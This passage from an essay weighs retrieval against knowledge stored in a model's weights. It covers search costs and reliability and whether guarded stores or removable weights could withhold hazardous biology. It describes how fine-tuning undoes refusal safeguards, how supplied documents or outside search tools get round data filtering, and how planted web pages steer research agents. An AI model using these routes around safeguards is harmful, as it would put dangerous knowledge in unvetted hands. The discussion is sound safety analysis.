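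Ryle's argument shows that some skill has to remain in the model, but it doesn't show how much or which skills. Karpathy could accept this, since the core model he proposes is supposed to keep general problem-solving. Developers could measure how much of a skill has to remain by adapting the pharmacology experiment suggested earlier. They would leave a skill, such as planning chemical syntheses, out of one model's training and give both models the best available instructions and tools. The tests of skill files don't measure this, because they add instructions to models that have already learned a great deal about the work. Until someone runs such an experiment, it is also hard to know whether developers could withhold a dangerous ability by keeping the documents about it in a restricted store.

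The first premise is also open to doubt. Collins thinks bodily skills stay tacit only because people compute too slowly. If he is right, a fast enough machine could follow rules that no cyclist could. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* argues instead that such skills are impossible to write down, however much anyone records. Even if rules can't capture a skill, it might still be taught by example.

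Collective knowledge is the hardest kind to write down. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes a recent argument by Collins and Thorne that scientists decide which papers to take seriously partly through conversation within small groups of experts, and that language models can't currently reach this knowledge. It would help a search agent when two papers disagree. But if the experts never write their judgements down, those judgements are missing from both the training text and the store, so they give an ordinary model no advantage over an offloaded one.

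## What looking things up costs in money, time and reliability

Suppose an offloaded model gets as many answers right as an ordinary model of the same size, but needs ten searches where the ordinary one needs none. Its users pay more, wait longer and depend on whatever pages the searches return. The definition of the offloading gap therefore gives both models the same budget, so that matching the ordinary model's accuracy by spending more doesn't count as closing the gap. Karpathy's core might avoid the extra cost because it is much smaller than the model it replaces, and the savings on computation could pay for the searches.

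### One question answered three ways

The answer to the earlier question was the skincare brand CeraVe. Suppose a large model can answer it correctly from memory. Suppose also that a small model can answer it correctly, either with ten searches or by reading a million-token prompt.

Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the list prices for late 2026. The large model here is Claude Fable 5.2, which costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The small one is Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 and $0.50. For prompts over 100,000 tokens, Haiku's prices rise to $0.50 and $2.50. Price has to stand in for size, because Anthropic doesn't say how large either model is. The other assumptions are:

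- The question takes 100 tokens, and the final answer takes 500, including the model's reasoning.
- The search tool's instructions add 300 tokens to the prompt.
- For each search, the model writes 200 tokens and gets back 2,500, which is Anthropic's figure for an average web page.
- The model rereads everything so far at each step, so k searches take 400(k + 1) + 2,700 · k(k + 1)/2 input tokens.
- Each search costs 1 cent, Anthropic's price, and takes one second.
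- Both models read 10,000 tokens a second and write 100. These speeds are guesses.
- Haiku can accept a million tokens. Metacto's *Claude API Pricing 2026* (2026) lists a window of that size, though the usable input may be slightly less. OpenAI, for example, limits input to GPT-6 Astra to 922,000 tokens.

| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Search fees | Total cost | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
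| Large model, from memory | 100 | 500 | – | 2.1 cents | 5 seconds |
| Small model, ten searches | 152,900 | 2,500 | 10 cents | 11.7 cents | 50 seconds |
| Small model, million-token prompt | 1,000,100 | 500 | – | 50.1 cents | 105 seconds |

Recall is the cheapest and fastest method by a wide margin, even though the large model, Fable, costs $40 per million output tokens, 80 times Haiku's $0.50. Search fees make up 86 percent of the second method's cost. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same fee of $10 per 1,000 searches, and Google charges $14 per 1,000 after 5,000 free searches a month.

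The result depends heavily on the number of searches. With one search, the small model costs 1.1 cents, half as much as recall, and with two it costs about the same as recall. The result also depends on how many tokens the large model generates. If it answers in 50 tokens, recall costs 0.3 cents, less than the small model with one search. If it reasons for 2,000 tokens first, recall costs 8.1 cents, and the small model can make seven searches for less.

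Someone who wants the large model to check its answer would have to pay for its searches too. Ten searches with Fable cost $1.42 under the same assumptions, about twelve times as much as with Haiku. So a small model saves a lot of money when both models have to search, but not when the large one can answer correctly without searching.

These figures will go out of date quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model, by about 80 percent, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. At the old price, the ten-search answer would have cost about 27 cents. OpenAI has since listed Luna's successor at $0.10 and $0.50, the same as Haiku's price for short prompts. Tokens for small models are now so cheap that further cuts would save little unless search fees also fell.

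### When caching changes the answer

Providers can cache a prompt by keeping the results of processing it, so the model doesn't have to process it again for the next question. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store a prompt for five minutes, or twice the normal price for an hour. Reading it back usually costs a tenth of the normal price.

With caching, the first question about a million-token prompt costs 62.6 cents, but each later one costs 5.1 cents and takes little more than the five seconds needed to write the answer. The average cost per question falls below that of ten searches at the eleventh question if all the questions arrive within five minutes, or at the eighteenth with the one-hour cache. Caching could suit a team of lawyers asking about one long contract, but it doesn't help with a single question. Even a cached question costs more than twice as much as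 recall, and caching doesn't stop accuracy from declining as prompts get longer.

Caching saves the small search agent only about one cent, because most of its cost is search fees, but it cuts the cost of ten searches with the large agent, which uses Fable, from $1.42 to 50 cents. A cached token costs four times as much with Fable as in a long Haiku prompt, while an uncached token costs 16 times as much. Caching therefore reduces the price advantage of small models, especially for agents that reread a long history at every step.

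### What more searches buy

OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* measures how accuracy and cost change when the model stays the same and the search service or search budget varies. OpenRouter sells access to other companies' models and search services, so these are a vendor's own measurements. The models could read only extracts from search results, not whole pages. A turn is one round of searching, which can include more than one query. These are the scores and average costs per question in August 2026, with search by Perplexity:

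| Model | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.8% ($0.14) | 66.5% ($0.51) | 89.0% ($0.99) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.3% ($0.20) | 65.2% ($0.29) | 82.4% ($0.50) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.7% ($0.017) | 57.0% ($0.037) | 74.0% ($0.099) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | – | – | 77.0% ($0.076) |

Luna, the cheaper model, scored 7.5 points higher with 25 search turns than Opus 5 did with five turns, at about a fifth of the cost. When both had 25 turns, Opus 5 scored 15 points higher than Luna but cost ten times as much.

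Opus costs about $1.11 per correct answer and DeepSeek V4 Flash about 10 cents. Opus's accuracy is 12 points higher, but it costs 91 cents more per question, so each extra correct answer costs about $7.60. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much a wrong answer would matter, so a law firm might gladly pay it, while someone settling a bet would not.

The choice of search service mattered more for the cheap models. With 25 turns, Opus scored between 82.2 and 89.0 percent depending on the service, while Luna scored between 56.0 and 74.0 percent. Some of that spread may be chance, because OpenRouter tested Luna with Perplexity on only 100 questions, so the score of 74.0 could easily be off by 8 or 9 points.

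OpenRouter also tried running a single search on the question before the model began, which is close to one-step retrieval. Opus scored only 11 to 12 percent this way, though at a lower reasoning setting. Most of the benefit of search on this test comes from being able to search again after reading the first results.

With 25 turns, the average time per question ranged from 1.9 to 2.9 minutes. Luna took about 1.5 minutes with five turns of Perplexity but 2.3 minutes with one, so fewer searches don't always mean a faster answer. A model may spend longer reasoning when it has little evidence.

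### Building and storing an index

A developer with its own index can avoid the fee for each web search, but has to pay to build and store the index. Singh and colleagues, who fitted the scaling law for retrieval, also estimated these costs. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. Converting a store of R tokens into vectors, with a network of Nₑ parameters, takes about 2NₑR. They used an 8-billion-parameter network for this, so a store of 20 billion tokens took:

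2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10⁹) = 3.2 × 10²⁰ operations

Building the store took 53 percent as much computation as training the 1-billion-parameter model and 24 percent as much as training the 3-billion one. For the smallest models, it took more computation than training did. But developers have to build each store only once, and several models can share it.

The compressed vectors and search index took up about 4 gigabytes, and the text took up as much as 80 more. Each query also adds about 1.2 × 10¹³ operations for the 1-billion-parameter model, mostly to read the five retrieved passages. A million queries add only 2 percent of the training computation, but about 49 million would equal it, and a popular service could reach that number quickly.

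By the same counting, a model with about 28 billion parameters could read a 128-token question and write a 100-token answer from memory with the same computation as the 1-billion-parameter model uses with its five passages. The comparison is rough because computers read tokens more efficiently than they write them, which favours the small model. Even so, reading long passages uses up much of the computation saved by choosing a small model.

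Each lookup in Cornell's Co-LMLM adds only one step and a short fact, rather than thousands of tokens of text. But its index is much larger than the model. When Feldman and colleagues extended the index from Wikipedia to educational web pages, it grew from about 240 million entries to 2.2 billion. At 128 bytes per vector, as in Singh and colleagues' index, the vectors alone would take about 280 gigabytes. The model's 360 million parameters take less than one gigabyte at two bytes each. A company can easily store an index that size, but a phone can't, which rules out offline lookups, and offline use was one of the attractions of a small model.

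### When the search results are wrong

A price per answer also assumes that the answer is worth having. Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, tested what happens to search agents when their sources are bad. They replaced the search engine with a simulator that works like this:

1. The agent sends a query as usual.
2. The simulator decides at random whether the result will be true or false. At 50 percent factuality, each result has an even chance of being true, and at 0 percent every result is false.
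3. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, writes one document to fit the query. For a true document, it works from the test's supporting evidence. For a false one, its instructions are to include severe factual errors.
4. The agent reads the document and either searches again or answers. It can make up to 100 searches.

They ran 12 systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA, which asks about facts from Wikipedia, and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus. This table combines the two sets and gives the percentage of right answers, followed by the percentage of confident wrong ones:

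| System | All results true | Half true | All false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 81.0 / 12.0 | 68.2 / 17.5 | 30.5 / 32.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 63.2 / 3.8 | 40.8 / 4.8 | 24.2 / 8.2 |
| DR-Tulu (8B) | 59.8 / 28.4 | 43.9 / 38.6 | 11.1 / 59.1 |
| Search-R1 (7B) | 80.2 / 19.5 | 51.0 / 49.0 | 10.5 / 89.5 |

In the remaining cases, the systems declined to answer, ran out of searches or failed to finish in the required format. At high effort, GPT-5 mini rarely gave a wrong answer, but it used up its 100 searches on 32 percent of the questions even when every result was true. When the results were true, Search-R1 did as well as GPT-5 mini at medium effort, but it almost never declined to answer when they were false.

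When half the documents were true, the systems could in principle have found the truth, because the true documents agreed with one another and the false ones generally didn't. Averaged over all 12 systems, the share of right answers fell from 66 percent with true results to 48 percent with mixed results and 17 percent with false results.

Almost all of that 17 percent comes from knowledge in the models' weights. With only false results, the systems averaged 34 percent on HotpotQA and 0.3 percent on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5 mini at medium effort answered 66 percent of the HotpotQA questions correctly without any search, and still got 60 percent right when every document was false. Search-R1 got only 32 percent right from memory. False documents reduced its score to at most 21 percent, so it lost at least a third of the answers it could get right without them.

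When looking up a fact its developers had removed, an offloaded model would be in the same position as the 12 systems tested on BrowseComp-Plus, with nothing in its weights to contradict a false page. It could still decline to answer. When the 12 systems got only false search results, they declined 34 percent of the questions and gave confident wrong answers to 41 percent. Training an offloaded model to compare sources might improve on this, since those systems weren't designed to work without stored facts.

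Bad sources also make search more expensive. Rousseau and colleagues combined tokens and searches into one cost measure. When they switched from fully reliable documents to false, irrelevant or untrustworthy ones, the average cost per question nearly doubled. Because fewer answers were right, the cost per correct answer roughly quadrupled.

These results come from a stress test and do not estimate how often agents fail on the real web. Few searches return only falsehoods, and a real search engine usually returns several documents that the agent can compare at once. In a sample of the documents, human judgements of accuracy matched the simulator's labels 85.5 percent of the time. The systems tested were small or light models, and the leading agents of late 2026 may do better.

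Models also make mistakes when they answer from memory. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 answered about 44 percent of the questions wrong from memory. Facts in the weights also go out of date. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff as April 30, 2026, so its knowledge was four months old when OpenAI released it in September. Recall errors are harder to trace and correct than errors in an index. But outsiders can plant errors on public web pages, and Rousseau and colleagues cite work in which attackers steered deep-research agents this way.

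### Where lookup is already cheaper

For an obscure or recent fact that one or two searches can find, a small model with search is already a better buy than a large model without it, which may cost twice as much and only produce a guess. The small model with search is also the better buy for questions about a company's private documents, which no public model has learned, and for research where the user can wait a few minutes and wants to see the sources. A company that controls its own index also runs less risk of retrieving false pages.

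Recall is still cheaper for common facts that a large model can state in a few words, and better for conversation, where a minute's delay would be intolerable. It also has an advantage in tasks that use many facts at once. Suppose a small model plans breakfasts for the man who takes simvastatin. A single search for foods that interact with the drug would cost about a cent, but checking 20 ingredients separately would cost about 26 cents. A large model that learned in training that grapefruit interacts with simvastatin can leave it out at no extra cost.

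## Whether guarded knowledge stores would make models safer

Some developers might accept higher costs and slower answers in exchange for control over who can use certain knowledge. Detailed virology is what researchers call dual-use knowledge, because it helps people develop vaccines but could also help someone develop a weapon. A model that learned it in training has that knowledge in every conversation, no matter who the user is.

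O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, suggest an alternative in a footnote. A provider could keep dual-use knowledge in databases that its models may consult only when they work for trusted users. The footnote stops there, but a complete scheme might work like this:

1. The developer decides which body of knowledge is hazardous and removes documents about it from the training text.
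2. It trains the model on the rest.
3. It puts the removed documents in an access-controlled store, which answers only authorised users.
4. It checks who applicants are and why they need the material, then gives access to those it approves, such as staff at a vaccine laboratory.
5. When an approved user asks a question, the model searches the store, and the system records the query and the passages it returned.
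6. If the records suggest misuse, the developer withdraws that user's access. It can also delete documents from the store, much as Feldman and colleagues deleted invented authors from Co-LMLM's.

### Refusals, restricted models and guarded stores

Developers can instead train a model to refuse hazardous requests, but this leaves the knowledge in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues cite work in which at most several hundred steps of further training undid even safeguards designed to resist tampering. Developers can also offer the whole model only to selected customers, but then nobody else can use it for harmless work.

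| Safeguard | Where the hazardous knowledge is | What unapproved users lose | What a thief gets by copying the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Answers to requests the model refuses | The knowledge, behind a refusal that further training can remove |
| Restricting the whole model | In the weights | The model | The knowledge |
| Guarded store | In the store | Whatever the filter removed | A model without the knowledge |

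A thief could steal the store too. It would be a searchable collection of the documents the developer considered most dangerous, so it would need at least as much protection as the weights.

### Why the size of the gap matters

A guarded store makes the model worse for both ordinary and vetted users. Ordinary users get a model that knows less about the hazardous subject and perhaps about related ones. Vetted users can get the knowledge back only by looking it up, so they still face the offloading gap.

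With a gap of 6 points, as in the invented example at the start, a virologist might well choose the ordinary model. If enough customers did the same, developers would have a commercial reason to put virology back in the weights, where everyone could use it. A gap of 1 or 2 points would be much easier to accept, especially if a law or an industry agreement required every company to accept it.

### Filtering hazardous text out of training

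O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested the first half of the scheme. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. Their filter first flagged any document that contained at least two keywords from a list, and a small classifier then judged the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

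The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword list flagged, about 8 percent of the main training text. This probably removed a lot of harmless biology. In the final stage of training, the keyword list flagged 9.4 percent of all documents and the classifier rejected 5.0 percent of the total, so nearly half of the flagged documents passed.

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for more dangerous ones. A model can score well on the standard version without knowing the biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, close to the roughly 50 percent at which they stopped training their unfiltered model. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a second version in which the model rates each answer separately.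 The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version, and showed no apparent loss on subjects unrelated to biology or on tests of common sense and reading.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on up to 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. Even training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid the added safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

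O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 training steps many in absolute terms, because someone who can run a hundred can almost certainly run thousands. They think good training text would be harder to obtain. The WMDP project's creators estimate that its data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material could be harder to assemble. But a guarded store would already contain such material, so anyone who stole the store could use it to retrain the model.

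### What the filtered models could do with documents

The filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When they were given the abstract with the question, filtered and unfiltered models both did well.

This is encouraging for vetted users. The two kinds of model were the same size and had the same amount of training and the same documents, so the comparison resembles the part of the pharmacology experiment where both models receive the right page. But the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test can't show whether a model trained without virology would find the right paper, notice that its method was flawed or give good advice about a vaccine trial.

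The same result is a problem for safety, because anyone who can find a suitable document can give it to the model. One possible remedy is circuit breaking, which trains a model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing. Models with this safeguard resisted answering even when they had the abstract. But circuit breaking would also stop a vetted user's model from reading the guarded store, so the provider would have to run a second version without the safeguard. None of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied documents.

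O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training text. This didn't reliably suppress the hazardous knowledge, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models learned enough biology to guess better.

### Designs that keep restricted data separate

The idea of dividing data by risk is older than *Deep Ignorance*. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) did it to reduce legal risk. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on public-domain text and freely licensed code, and put copyrighted or private text in a datastore that the model consulted only when it ran. Removing a document from the datastore guaranteed that it could no longer affect the model's predictions.

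They compared SILO with Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on text with legal risks. SILO searched its datastore with the kNN-LM method. These are perplexities, so lower is better:

| Text | SILO alone | SILO with datastore | Pythia alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
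| Average of eight kinds | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

On average, the datastore closed 91 percent of the difference. But Pythia had no datastore, so this again compares a model that can look things up with one that can't. Pythia did better than SILO when Min and colleagues gave it a datastore too. They traced most of the remaining gap to SILO's own predictions rather than to the search, which suggests that the missing training still mattered. A simpler method, which put a retrieved passage in front of the text, closed only 27 percent of the original difference. Vetted users of a guarded store would probably use something closer to this method, though with a much better model and search system.

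Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, keep restricted knowledge in separate weights instead of a text store. One use they have in mind is privileged access, where a company's model draws on private code only for engineers with permission to see it. The design works like this:

1. The developer trains a model with 7 billion parameters on public text.
2. Each owner of private data copies the model's feed-forward networks and trains the copy on that data, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The copy is called an expert.
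3. The developer combines the experts with the public model, and a router chooses which of them process each token.
4. Whoever runs the model can leave out any expert without retraining.

With seven added experts, the average score on a wide range of tests rose from 42.4 to 52.4. In a smaller version with three added experts, the combined model averaged 47.8. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on the pooled data scored 46.3 with the same compute and 51.5 with twice as much. Keeping the data separate therefore did not lower the average score at equal compute, although the ordinary model had trained on only half as much of the data.

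Leaving out the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks. A provider could likewise leave out a virology expert for everyone except vetted users. The public model would then lack what the expert learned from the virology data, but it might have learned some of the same facts from public text.

An expert can also hold skills. With all seven experts, the mathematics score rose from 8.2 to 48.5, a gain that a store of mathematics papers might not have produced. But an expert's log can record only that someone used it, while a text store's log can show which document the model read.

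### Weights that can be switched off

Another approach is to train one model on everything while steering particular knowledge into weights that the developer can later remove. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) first shows why removing knowledge from an ordinary model is difficult. A small model memorised ordinary stories using much of the same machinery it used for language in general, so removing the stories also damaged its language.

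They then tried reserving some neurons for repeated text and letting only those learn from it. The model learned general language less well, and the rest of the network came to depend on the reserved neurons, so removing them still harmed the model.

Their solution is to let shared neurons learn from every passage and to add a pool of "sink" neurons, a few of which switch on for each passage. Other text interferes with what the shared neurons have memorised about a passage but affects that passage's sinks much less, so the memorised wording builds up in the sinks. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks removed at least half of the models' advantage on repeated stories over unseen ones. Ghosal and colleagues left open whether someone could still extract the text deliberately.

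Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, apply the method to whole sources. They trained a model with a billion parameters on Wikipedia and treated each of its 6 million or so articles as a separate source. In each layer, an article used 500 shared neurons and 100 of 8,000 sinks, chosen by a random-number generator from its title. Two articles have on average

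100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25

sinks in common, so their knowledge stays mostly separate even though there are far more articles than sinks.

To remove an article, the researchers switched from its sinks to those of the most similar article. They compared the result with a model retrained without the article. A model counted as knowing a fact if it gave the right answer a higher probability than it gave plausible wrong answers on average. The two methods had nearly the same effect. Most facts found in only one article disappeared, while facts found in several articles survived.

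A second test treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source. With that source's sinks off, the model predicted the books' text no better than a model that had never been trained on them, and it relearned the books just as slowly. A standard unlearning method lost its effect within 10 training steps. The design did not reduce general ability, averaging 56.0 percent on four tests compared with 55.5 percent for an ordinary model.

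This approach could give vetted users hazardous knowledge with almost no offloading gap, because the knowledge would still be in the weights. The provider would have to keep the sinks private, since anyone who had them could switch them on. It would also have to decide before training which sources are hazardous. A dangerous fact that appeared in many sources would end up in the shared neurons, which the provider can't remove. Ghosal and colleagues tested only models with a billion parameters, and they don't yet know how to preserve the separation when a developer trains the model further to make it useful.

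### Four conditions for a safety benefit

Whether the restricted knowledge sits in a store or in removable weights, withholding it makes a model substantially safer only if:

1. the knowledge isn't available from open sources
2. the model can't work it out from what it still knows
3. fine-tuning can't restore it cheaply
4. the danger lies more in facts than in skill.

In the Wikipedia experiment, some facts that appeared in only one article survived that article's removal, even in the retrained model, apparently because the model could infer them from other articles. A larger model that reasons well could probably infer more. So if a 6.9-billion-parameter model lacks the filtered knowledge, that is only weak evidence that a leading model trained on the same text would lack it too. A developer would have to test each new model, ideally with experts trying to lead it to the missing knowledge.

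Fine-tuning matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because a provider that keeps the weights on its own servers can decide what training to allow. For downloadable models, *Deep Ignorance* gives good evidence that filtering makes the missing knowledge harder to restore, but not that it makes restoring it impossible.

Whether the condition about facts and skill holds depends on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues point out that removing toxic text from training doesn't reliably stop models from producing it. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. Skills such as programming are also spread across much ordinary text. A model that programs well might find a weakness in software without having read about it, so computer security is probably a poor fit for a guarded store. Specific facts may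 matter more in biology, but if the main obstacle to a dangerous project is tacit laboratory skill, withholding documents would prevent less harm than it seems to.

### When search returns what the developer withheld

The condition about open sources conflicts with the main hope for offloading, that a model can look up what its weights lack. If it can, an unapproved user's model can also look up any hazardous facts that are on the open web. A developer could switch off web search for unapproved users, but those users would then lose the tool that makes up for everything else missing from the weights.

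O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model with search adds little danger when hazardous information is easy to find, because a person could use the search engine directly. This is convincing for a fact stated on one page, but less so for information scattered across many papers, which a search agent can collect and combine for someone who lacks the patience or training to do so.

A defender could also argue that search is easier to supervise than memory. The provider can see each query and page, record them and block some, whereas a model that recalls a fact from its weights produces no query to inspect. But a filter for search results would make the same kinds of mistakes as a filter for training text, and it would stop working once someone downloaded the weights and connected them to a different search tool.

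Another reply is that a safeguard can be useful without being perfect. The missing background knowledge might make it harder for unapproved users to misuse a model. A model that has never learned the hazardous parts of virology might be unable to choose the right search terms or tell which of two conflicting papers is more reliable. The guarded store would give vetted users a selected and organised collection in place of the open web.

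A guarded store would make models safer only if the offloading gap were small with the store and large with the open web. Researchers could test this by giving the same filtered model each source in turn and having experts judge its answers. As search agents improve, the open web may become nearly as useful as the store, and vetting users would then add little protection.
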